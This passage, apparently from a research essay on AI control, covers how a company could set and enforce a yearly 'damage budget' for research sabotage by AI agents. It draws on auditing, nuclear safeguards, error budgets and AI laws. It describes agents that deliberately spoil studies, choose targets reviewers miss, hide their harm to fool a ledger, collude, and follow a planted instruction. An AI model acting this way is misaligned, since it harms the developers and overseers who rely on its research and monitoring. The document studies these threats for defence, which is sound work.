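At five days per success, the company would choose the protocol that stops 90% of attacks, which gives a budget of 200 successes a year. At 50 days per success, it would choose the one that stops 99%, which gives a budget of 20. In either case, it should use the agents only if their work is worth more than the total loss and more than what it could get elsewhere, such as from people or an older model.

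This method shows what safeguards cost, and it doesn't need a value for Z. It is the right method if damage is roughly proportional to the number of successes. But if 20 successes would cause a disaster, a budget of 200 is useless, and the calculation won't show this unless the damage estimate already includes the disaster.

A more serious objection is that the company gets most of the value while other people may bear much of the damage. The company also estimates both, and it can make a weak protocol look acceptable by being optimistic about either one or by assuming that sabotage is unlikely. If it assumes a 10% chance that the agents are sabotaging and multiplies the damage by that, the totals in the five-day column become 600, 700 and 2,010, and the weakest protocol has the lowest total. That protocol looks acceptable only because of a guess about the agents' intentions, and if they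 are sabotaging, 1,000 attacks a year would succeed under it.

### Comparing with the honest baseline

The company already has about 500 honest mistakes a year. It could decide that sabotage may add at most 10% to that, or 50 successful attacks a year. This approach needs neither a value for Z nor a price for each error, and it ties the budget to a level of harm the company has shown it can tolerate.

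The main problem with counting errors is that 50 deliberate ones can do far more harm than 50 honest ones. Honest mistakes occur more or less at random, while a saboteur can choose the tasks that matter most and the errors reviewers are most likely to miss. Measuring the research value lost to each kind of error would help, but the company would then have to estimate what its research is worth, which counting avoids.

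The method also allows more sabotage when a model makes more honest mistakes. If the next model makes 1,000 honest mistakes a year, the allowance for sabotage doubles to 100, although the research has become less reliable and can probably absorb less sabotage.

With these invented numbers, the three methods give budgets of 11, 200 and 50. The company should probably treat the figure it gets by working back from Z as a ceiling, and let the value of the work lower it but never raise it. The honest baseline seems best as a check. If the budget is far below the baseline, the company can't verify it by counting flawed results and will have to rely on red-team tests.

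### A reference line of one billion dollars

Developers have mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and have rarely stated how much harm they would accept. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to translate some of these thresholds into a common unit. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, their measure is expected annual harm:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

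They calculate this for each type of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. The same formula gives the expected total damage from research sabotage.

For cyberattacks, the paper compares the added damage with a reference line of $1 billion a year. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In the central calculation, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

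Anterola and colleagues describe their parameter values as illustrative, and they base several only on their own judgement. They make a strong claim only about public access, which stays above the threshold even if cybercrime costs $100 billion. The calculation leaves out defensive uses of AI, but about $18 billion of harm would remain even if these cancelled all the harm from the low-skill attacks.

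The $1 billion figure comes from California's SB 53, where it applies to a single incident. Anterola and colleagues warn that their annual total is a different quantity. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, and most of those attacks are individually far too small to count as catastrophes. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from a million frauds of $1,000 each or from a 1% annual chance of a $100 billion disaster. Only the disaster would meet SB 53's threshold.

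This caveat matters even more for a damage budget, because a figure that lawmakers chose for one event has no special authority as a limit on a year's accumulated harm. One person could reasonably consider $1 billion very strict because it is 0.2% of the estimated cost of cybercrime, while another could reasonably consider it a lot of money to let criminals take.

For automated AI research, the paper proposes watching for an unusual increase in the rate of AI progress rather than using expected harm, because this capability has no single route to harm. Such monitoring might reveal that AI systems are speeding up research, but it wouldn't limit how much of the research they could spoil.

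Its lowest cyber threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimate either. A model crosses it when the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate on a simulated 32-step network attack is above zero. Anterola and colleagues intend the interval to prevent one lucky result from putting a model over the threshold, but the lower end of the type of interval they use is above zero after a single success, however many trials there were. A sabotage budget has to use the upper end, because the company needs evidence that the sabotage rate is low.

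### Legal triggers and acceptance criteria

*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most capable models will contribute to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

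New York's original bill, as published by the State Senate, used a different trigger. It defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, and did not specify that the harm had to come from a single incident. According to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, this version barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

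The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces this with California's definition, including its reference to a single incident. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* that the two definitions are now the same. The clearest remaining difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 15 days after discovery in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

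Three hundred slightly wrong safety studies do not look like a single incident. Neither law defines "incident" by itself, so a lawyer might argue that a whole sabotage campaign counts as one incident, but wasted research time does not clearly count as property damage. Research sabotage would more plausibly come under these laws if it helped cause a later disaster, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

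Both laws also require developers to report one kind of model behaviour even if it causes no damage. Developers must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit this and the behaviour shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This could cover some research sabotage, but the developer would have to recognise the sabotage first, and the increased risk must still be of a catastrophe caused by a single incident.

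Neither law sets a damage budget. Each requires large developers to publish and follow a framework with their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to assess the risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. In New York, violating the framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A company that put a damage budget in its framework would therefore probably be bound by it, which is a reason to take the budget seriously, but a cautious legal department might leave it out for the same reason.

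The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of general-purpose AI, comes closer to requiring a budget. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm. Under Commitment 4 (as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu), signatories specify criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether their model meets them, and use the result to decide whether to proceed.

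Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that the criteria use risk tiers, which providers must define in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities. Providers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, but they can't adjust it when a release is near. They may release the model only if every systemic risk is acceptable.

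Fixing the criteria in advance is the part of the code most worth copying. Capability tiers can't replace a damage budget, because two companies could use equally capable models under very different protocols and suffer very different amounts of sabotage. The code also lets the provider choose the acceptable level, so the people who bear the harm still have no say in it.

### Performance materiality in auditing

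Auditors have long dealt with errors that are too small to matter individually. An error in a company's accounts is material if, alone or together with others, it could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The auditor sets a threshold amount, called materiality.

The auditor then plans the work around a lower amount, called performance materiality. *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (ISA 320), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board in 2010, defines this as an amount low enough that uncorrected and undetected errors are unlikely to add up to more than materiality. *Materiality in planning and performing an audit*, from Britain's Financial Reporting Council, explains that an auditor who looks only for individually material errors overlooks the total of the small ones and leaves no margin for undetected errors.

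For example, an auditor might set materiality at $10 million and performance materiality at $7 million, leaving a $3 million margin for undetected errors. The gap between a Z of 20 and an average of 11 gives the AI company a similar margin, but it allows only for random variation. The company needs a further margin for uncertainty about the success rate.

A companion standard, ISA 450, covers errors left uncorrected at the end of an audit. In the Australian version from the AUASB, the auditor first checks whether materiality is still appropriate given the company's actual results, then judges the uncorrected errors individually and together. An AI company could do the same with Z, because if one safety method has become more important during the year, fewer errors may be enough to cause an unacceptable outcome.

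The comparison fails mainly because accounts are measured in money. A $2 million error is twice as large as a $1 million error, and an auditor can check many of the figures against bank statements and other outside records. Research errors have no natural common unit, and often the only way to check a result is to repeat the work.

Auditors have to consider fraud, but they expect most errors to be honest. Control evaluators assume that the same adversary could be behind all the work, which makes estimating the undetected errors from the detected ones much more dangerous than it is in an audit.

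### Eight kilograms of plutonium

Nuclear inspectors plan for a deliberate adversary. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive can't be ruled out. For plutonium, this is 8 kg.

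A country could remove all 8 kg at once, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or remove it in small amounts over an accounting period, such as 160 g on each of 50 occasions, which it calls protracted diversion. The first is a concentrated threat and the second is a diffuse one. The IAEA's inspection goal has a separate component for each. For protracted diversion, inspectors must be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over the accounting period. For abrupt diversion, they must make periodic checks during the year so that they could notice it in time.

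A quantity is only part of the goal. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group proposed numbers in 1977 for the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. The IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines, not requirements. To use a Z of 20, an AI company also needs to know how soon it would notice 20 successes, how likely it is to notice them, and how often honest mistakes would look like a campaign.

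The IAEA's definition of a significant quantity is also a good model for choosing Z. The 8 kg figure is the approximate amount at which the possibility of making a bomb can't be excluded, not the amount a country needs to make one. An AI company that is unsure whether its research could survive 20, 50 or 200 errors could similarly set Z at the lowest number for which it can't rule out an unacceptable outcome.

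Measurement error makes deliberate harm hard to detect in both nuclear safeguards and AI control. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.1%, its records could be off by 8 kg even if nothing was stolen. Similarly, a campaign of 20 attacks falls within the normal variation in a count of 500 honest mistakes. The IAEA acknowledges that it can't give absolute assurance and aims for credible assurance instead.

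But plutonium is easier to account for than spoiled research. It doesn't vanish, so inspectors can weigh what enters a plant and what leaves. One kilogram is about as useful to a bomb-maker as another, and physics sets a minimum amount needed for a bomb. With research, nobody can measure the good ideas that an agent withheld, and one spoiled study can matter a thousand times as much as another. Z can also fall when a model becomes more capable. Finally, a significant quantity describes a danger that begins near a threshold, whereas spoiled research does some harm from the first study.

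### Does a budget grant permission?

One objection is that any budget above zero allows an adversary to do that much harm. If the company believed that its agents were sabotaging 11 studies a year, it would not accept the sabotage just because the limit was 11.

The budget of 11 is a limit on what the agents could do if they tried as hard as the red team did, not an amount of sabotage the company should accept. The company would still correct every error it found, and evidence of actual sabotage would be a reason to act at any level. If the red team found the best strategy, learning the budget wouldn't help the agents do more damage on average, but it could help them time their attacks. A company worried about this can't rely on the attacks being independent.

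A company could guarantee that it meets a damage budget of zero only by not using the agents at all. Even a protocol with a 99.99% chance of stopping each attack would have an 18% chance of letting through at least one of 2,000.

That would mean losing a year of the agents' work, which would take people 50,000 to 150,000 days. If 11 errors each lose the 596 researcher-days calculated earlier for an error that lasts two years, the total loss is about 6,600 days, or between 4% and 13% of the work. Giving up all of the work to avoid that loss would waste more research time than it saved. It could also be dangerous if the company stopped using AI for safety research but kept using it to build more capable models. This argument covers only lost time, so it can't justify a high chance of releasing a dangerous model. The company needs the 1% limit on reaching Z to keep that chance low.

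The damage budget can also be compared with the rate of honest mistakes. A company that accepts 500 honest mistakes a year can't claim that its research needs to be perfect, and 11 attacks would add about 2% to that number. But much of the objection still holds if the agents can choose their targets. If ten decisive tasks again account for half the value of the research, and each error, honest or deliberate, destroys the value of its task, 500 random mistakes would destroy about 5% of the year's value, while 11 well-chosen attacks could destroy 50%.

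The company can give the decisive tasks a separate budget, and a budget of zero may be practical for them. If the company can tell in advance which ten tasks are decisive, it could have people do them without the agents and keep the budget of 11 for the rest. The ten tasks would take people between 50 and 150 days, a tiny part of the year's work.

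## Keeping to the budget during deployment

A budget of 11 spoiled tasks a year covers the whole company, but the people who decide what agents may do usually run one project each. The company has to turn the total into limits these people can follow, and track how much of the budget they have used.

### Dividing the total

Suppose the company accepts 20 units of damage a year and has 50 projects. If each project lead treats 1 unit, or 5% of the budget, as negligible, the projects could together cause 50 units of damage, two and a half times the budget, without anyone breaking a rule. To stay within the budget, the average allowance can be at most 0.4 units per project, and it has to shrink whenever the company starts another project.

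*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates the same mistake with AI agents that buy supplies. Each of 50 agents may place orders of up to $50,000, and their owner can tolerate $250,000 of unrecoverable losses in a day. When a price alert prompts all the agents to buy at once, every order is within its own limit, but the losses average 2.4 times what the owner can tolerate. The same limits are safe with 10 agents, but with 1,000 the losses are 48 times the tolerance. A shared budget that counts every order against one total keeps the losses at about half the tolerance, whatever the number of agents. The multiples depend on invented numbers, but any fixed limit per agent will fail if the owner adds enough agents.

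Google has a rule of thumb for dividing a service's permitted failures among its critical components. Each component must have one more nine of reliability than the service, so a service that aims for 99.99% needs components that reach 99.999%. Each component may then cause a tenth of the permitted failures, which works for up to ten components. If fifty projects each got a tenth of the budget, they could together use five times the budget.

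Equal shares are also a poor choice when some tasks are riskier than others. The company could instead estimate an upper limit on the average number of successful attacks per task, for each type of task, and check that the total fits:

| Type of task | Tasks a year | Upper limit per task | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine checks | 8,000 | 0.0005 | 4.0 |
| Experiments that others build on | 1,900 | 0.002 | 3.8 |
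| Shared code | 90 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| Decisive tasks, done by people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 9.6 |

This leaves 1.4 of the 11 in reserve. The company needs to test most where the division sets the lowest limits. By the rule of three, a limit of 0.0005 requires 6,000 test tasks without a success, while a limit of 0.02 requires only 150.

The company also needs limits for both short and long periods. Mohammadi points out that short-period limits restrict bursts and long-period limits restrict campaigns. If the company allowed two spoiled tasks a month and had no annual limit, it would accept up to 24 a year. If it had only the annual limit of 11, the agents could spoil all 11 tasks in one week.

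Limits for projects, teams and the whole company can apply at the same time, so that a task goes ahead only if it fits under all of them. The project limits can then add up to more than 20 units, because the company limit still caps the total. This lets projects use allowances that others don't need, but it also means one project can use up everyone's share. In one of Mohammadi's simulations, a rogue group of agents reduced the other groups to 48% of their normal work. Capping each group at 60% of the shared budget raised this to 89%.

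### A ledger of expected harm

To apply such limits during the year, the company needs a running total. Zhang and colleagues include an optional harm ledger in *CASEL*, which adds up an upper estimate of each act's expected harm. If the next act's estimate would take the total past the limit, the act can't run directly and has to go through extra scrutiny. With a limit of 1, acts estimated at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 can run, bringing the total to 0.9. An act estimated at 0.3 then can't run directly, but a later one at 0.1 can.

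Zhang and colleagues prove that the expected total harm from the acts that run directly stays within the limit B, on two premises:

- Whenever an act runs directly, its expected harm, given everything known at that moment, is no more than its charge.
- The charges for acts that run directly never add up to more than B.

Let X be the harm an act does if it runs, r its charge, and D equal to 1 if it runs directly and 0 if it doesn't. The proof has four steps:

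1. By the time of the decision, D and r are fixed. If the act runs directly, its expected harm is at most r. If it doesn't, it adds neither harm nor a charge to this total. Either way, the expected value of DX is at most Dr.
2. Because this is true in every situation that could arise, it is also true on average, so E[DX] ≤ E[Dr].
3. Expectations add up, so the expected total harm is at most the expected total of the charges.
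4. The total of the charges never exceeds B, so its average can't exceed B either. The expected total harm is therefore at most B.

The proof holds even if the acts aren't independent. But it limits only the average harm, so the harm in a particular year can still be well above B.

The first premise is much harder to satisfy than the second. Zhang and colleagues warn that a charge must be at least as high as the true expected harm, and that a well-calibrated best estimate does not meet this condition. In their simulation, which used best estimates, the true expected harm exceeded the charge for 54% of the acts that ran directly. The harm from those acts exceeded the budget by 10% when the limit was 0.04 and by 2% when it was 0.08. These overshoots are small, presumably because overestimates offset most of the underestimates.

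The ledger also leaves out harm from acts that went through extra scrutiny and still went wrong. With a nominal budget of 0.08, that harm came to 0.086 per run, which brought the total to about 0.167, roughly twice the budget.

With the same amount of compute, using the ledger raised average harm from 0.123 to 0.167 and the share of runs with a severe error from 7.0% to 11.8%. Once the ledger was full, low-risk acts late in a run received scrutiny that would have been more useful elsewhere. A company could make the same mistake if minor tasks used up its budget by October and it then carefully checked trivial work in November. It seems better to direct scrutiny at risky tasks all year and keep the ledger as a backstop.

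### When the harm is hidden

Honest estimates err in both directions, but a system that hides its harm makes the charges too low in the cases where it does damage. Suppose 1,000 acts are charged at 0.01 each, for a total of 10. If the true expected harm is 0.005 for half of them and 0.015 for the other half, the errors cancel out and the total is correct. If the agents can make every act appear to have an expected harm of 0.01 when it is really 0.05, the true total is 50 but the ledger still shows 10. The charges add up correctly in both cases, so the second premise of the proof holds. Hidden harm breaks only the first premise, and the company gets no warning because the ledger looks the same.

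In Mohammadi's simulations, too, charging too little was harder to notice than charging too much. When charges were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs, with no sign of trouble in the ledger. When charges were four times too high, the error was obvious because only 5% of the proposed spending went ahead. In a simulation where colluding agents passed off final payments as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs.

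For this reason, the company shouldn't base a charge on how harmless the work looks or on what the agent says about it. The upper limit from a red-team test of the same type of task is a better basis, because the red team was also trying to hide the harm. The ledger total is then the number of tasks multiplied by the tested rates. The company can use it to avoid assigning more work, or riskier work, than its tests justify, but not to tell whether anyone is sabotaging the work. For example, doubling the number of shared-code tasks in the table to 180 would raise the total from 9.6 to 11.4 and exceed the budget, even though each task was as safe as before.

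### Harm per step and harm per run

A company can also keep to a limit on paper because it has divided the harm by the wrong number. The safeguard that Yu and colleagues tuned to the rate of harmful actions, mentioned earlier, had this problem. Their ledger covers five categories of harm: leaks of private data, financial actions, irreversible actions, social actions such as messages, and security events. For the two models they used, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, the results were:

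| Model | Limit | Harm per step | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% |

In every row, harm per step is below the limit and harm per run is above it. Yu and colleagues prove that this can happen with any limit if the runs are long enough. Splitting the same work into twice as many steps would halve the harm per step without preventing any harm.

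When the limit was applied to whole runs instead, the average share of runs with harm stayed below it. This result depends on future runs resembling the recorded ones, and a saboteur could make them differ. It also depends on a ledger that nobody has independently checked for errors. The share of runs with harm doesn't count repeated harm within a run, and the 130 harmful Qwen2.5 runs contained 169 harmful events.

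The denominator should be the unit in which the harm matters. If the total over a year matters, the budget should be a count, with no denominator. A limit of 0.11% of tasks allows 11 spoiled tasks when the agents do 10,000, and 110 if they do 100,000 the next year. But the number of errors that would ruin the company's safety research might still be 20.

### Error budgets in software

Engineers who run large online services have kept budgets of this kind for years. An error budget is the amount of failure that a reliability target allows. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service with a target of 99.9%. If the service receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, it may fail 1,000 of them. Once failures over the preceding four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems, until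 the service meets its target again. Changes cause roughly 70% of outages, so halting them addresses the most likely cause.

Google's *Embracing Risk* says the budget is meant to settle a conflict between developers, who want to release features quickly, and the engineers responsible for reliability. When little of the budget is left, developers have their own reason to test more. *The CASE Framework* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents, counting invented actions, policy breaches and cost overruns against an error budget. It gives agents less autonomy as the budget runs down and stops expanding their autonomy when the budget is gone. However, the budget is a fixed share of all decisions, so the number of failures it allows grows with the amount of work. That suits outages, because users care how often the service fails them, but it doesn't suit harm that accumulates towards a threshold.

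Accidental outages are easy to count against an error budget because a failed request usually leaves a record immediately. Google measures failures with a monitoring system that neither the development team nor the reliability team controls. If half of all requests fail for an hour, engineers can calculate the same day that the outage used about 70% of the 30-day budget for a service with a 99.9% success target.

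Service operators can tell that an error budget has run out even when they don't understand the failure. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) describes a hypothetical service that starts failing 0.15% of its requests, against a budget of 0.1%, for a reason that nobody can find for weeks. The monitoring still shows that the 30-day budget has run out after 20 days, and releases stop. With research sabotage, a reviewer has to understand what is wrong with a study before anyone can count the failure, and the saboteur chooses errors that reviewers are likely to miss.

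Even unintentional faults can go uncounted when the monitoring is broken. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in a working AI agent system, mentions 67 checks that had run on empty text for months, so they would have found nothing no matter what the system did. The remedy was to introduce violations on purpose and see whether the checks caught them, much as a company can plant errors to test its reviewers.

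A company can still adopt the practice of halting work when the budget is used up, as long as it counts estimated charges rather than recorded incidents. Halting would mean giving the remaining tasks to people or an older, trusted model.

### Damage that outlasts the year

Error budgets usually recover with time. Nobl9, which sells software for tracking them, distinguishes two kinds of period. The budget resets in full at the start of each calendar period, whereas in a rolling period it returns gradually as old failures drop out. Either is reasonable for a game, because a request that failed in December does little harm in January.

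A spoiled study from December can still mislead people in January. If the company resets its budget of 11 every year, it accepts an average of 22 spoiled tasks over two years. The chance of at least 20 spoiled tasks is about 69% over those two years, compared with 1% in a single year. A rolling one-year budget stops agents from using one allowance in late December and another in early January, but it doesn't account for damage that lasts longer than a year.

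Mohammadi simulated a campaign spread over three budget periods, and resetting the budget each period let 72% of the campaign through. A single ledger for all three periods, with a limit of one and a half times the tolerance, either shut down the work or made no difference. So the company can't just make the period longer.

A better rule would keep each charge in the ledger until the company stops relying on the study, or until someone other than a copy of the same model has repeated it and corrected any error. If studies stay in use for three years and nobody repeats them, the budget of 11 has to cover three years of charges, or about 3.7 a year. If the company promptly repeated half of them, the budget would allow about 7.3 a year.

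### Copies that fail together

The proof in *CASEL* allows for correlated errors, but only because it concerns averages. A 0.5% chance of a flaw that lets all 2,000 attacks through adds 10 to the ledger, which is within a budget of 11.

Agents in the same situation often act alike. Mohammadi examined recorded tests in which agents working on different tasks came across the same planted instruction. On average, 84% of the agents then took the same kind of outside action. In the purchasing simulation, a shared event that made losses harder to recover caused 59% of runs to exceed the tolerance while the ledger still showed them within budget. Raising the charges after detecting the event helped only if it was done almost immediately. In a burst lasting 50 time steps, a delay of five steps still left 39% of runs over the limit, and a delay of ten was no better than not detecting the event.

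The company should therefore also limit how much work can go out before anyone could notice a shared failure. Its agents finish about 190 tasks a week. If a failure affects every task and takes a week to notice, the damage could be 17 times the annual budget before any of it appears in the ledger.

### Harm discovered late

If a company counts only recorded incidents against its budget, a study spoiled in February without anyone noticing adds nothing to that month's total. If someone finds the error in November, the company has to decide which month to count it in. Counting it only in February corrects a record that no longer affects any decision, while counting it only in November makes the earlier months look safer than they were. It makes sense to correct the February figure and also count the damage in the current balance for as long as it lasts. Thurgood's policy similarly requires a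 team to work on reliability if misclassified errors were left out of the budget and would have pushed the service below its target.

A late discovery can matter mainly because it means other charges were too low. Suppose the company learns near the end of the year that its red team overlooked a strategy, and that the limit for experiments should have been 0.006 per task instead of 0.002. The charge for all 1,900 experiments rises from 3.8 to 11.4, and the year's total rises from 9.6 to 17.2. The company went over its budget months ago, and it can't block experiments that have already run. It can only look for the damage, repair what it finds and use the higher charge from then on.

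Waiting for observed losses is a poor way to enforce a limit when losses are observed late. Mohammadi tested a rule that stopped all purchases once observed losses reached the tolerance. Final losses were 1.03 times the tolerance with instant observation, but 2.2 times with a delay of 50 time steps. For research, the delay could be months or years.

### Pressure to raise the limit

When the budget runs out in October, the company will still have projects that people want to finish. Google acknowledges that a team struggling to launch new features may choose to loosen its target, and that an error budget works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches. Under Thurgood's policy, disputes go to the chief technology officer. For a sabotage budget, disputes would be better settled by someone who isn't responsible for delivering the research.

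There can be good reasons to continue after the budget runs out. Tipton and Bramley's policy deliberately favours development speed, and an exhausted 30-day budget doesn't by itself stop releases if the engineers have found and fixed the cause. This is sensible for outages, since next month should be better, but less so when past errors still count towards Z, because fixing the cause doesn't remove them.

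Mohammadi proposes recording approved exceptions separately and leaving the limit unchanged. In the simulation, a limited number of exceptions brought normal work back to 93% of its usual level after a burst and added $75,000 of knowingly accepted losses. Doubling the budget instead led to losses above the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. But harm from exceptions still adds to the total, even when it is recorded separately. If the company has used its whole budget of 11 and approves exceptions worth another 3, the chance of reaching 20 spoiled tasks rises from about 1% to about 8%. Whoever approves the exceptions should see that higher figure.

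The company can also relax the budget without touching the limit, by lowering the charge for each action. Halving every charge has the same effect as doubling the limit, and fewer people would notice. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) guards against something similar in a scheme that sets aside money for each risky act by an AI agent. The amount that separates low-risk payments from high-risk ones is public and stays fixed however much of the budget remains, so a company can't use a large reserve to quietly reclassify large refunds as low-risk.

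A sabotage budget needs the same protection. New charges should require new tests and the same approval as a new limit. They should normally wait until the next period to take effect, unless they are higher than the old ones. If the company learns in October that its research could survive 40 errors rather than 20, it has a good reason to raise the limit for next year. It should still ask why nobody looked into this in March, when little of the budget had been used.
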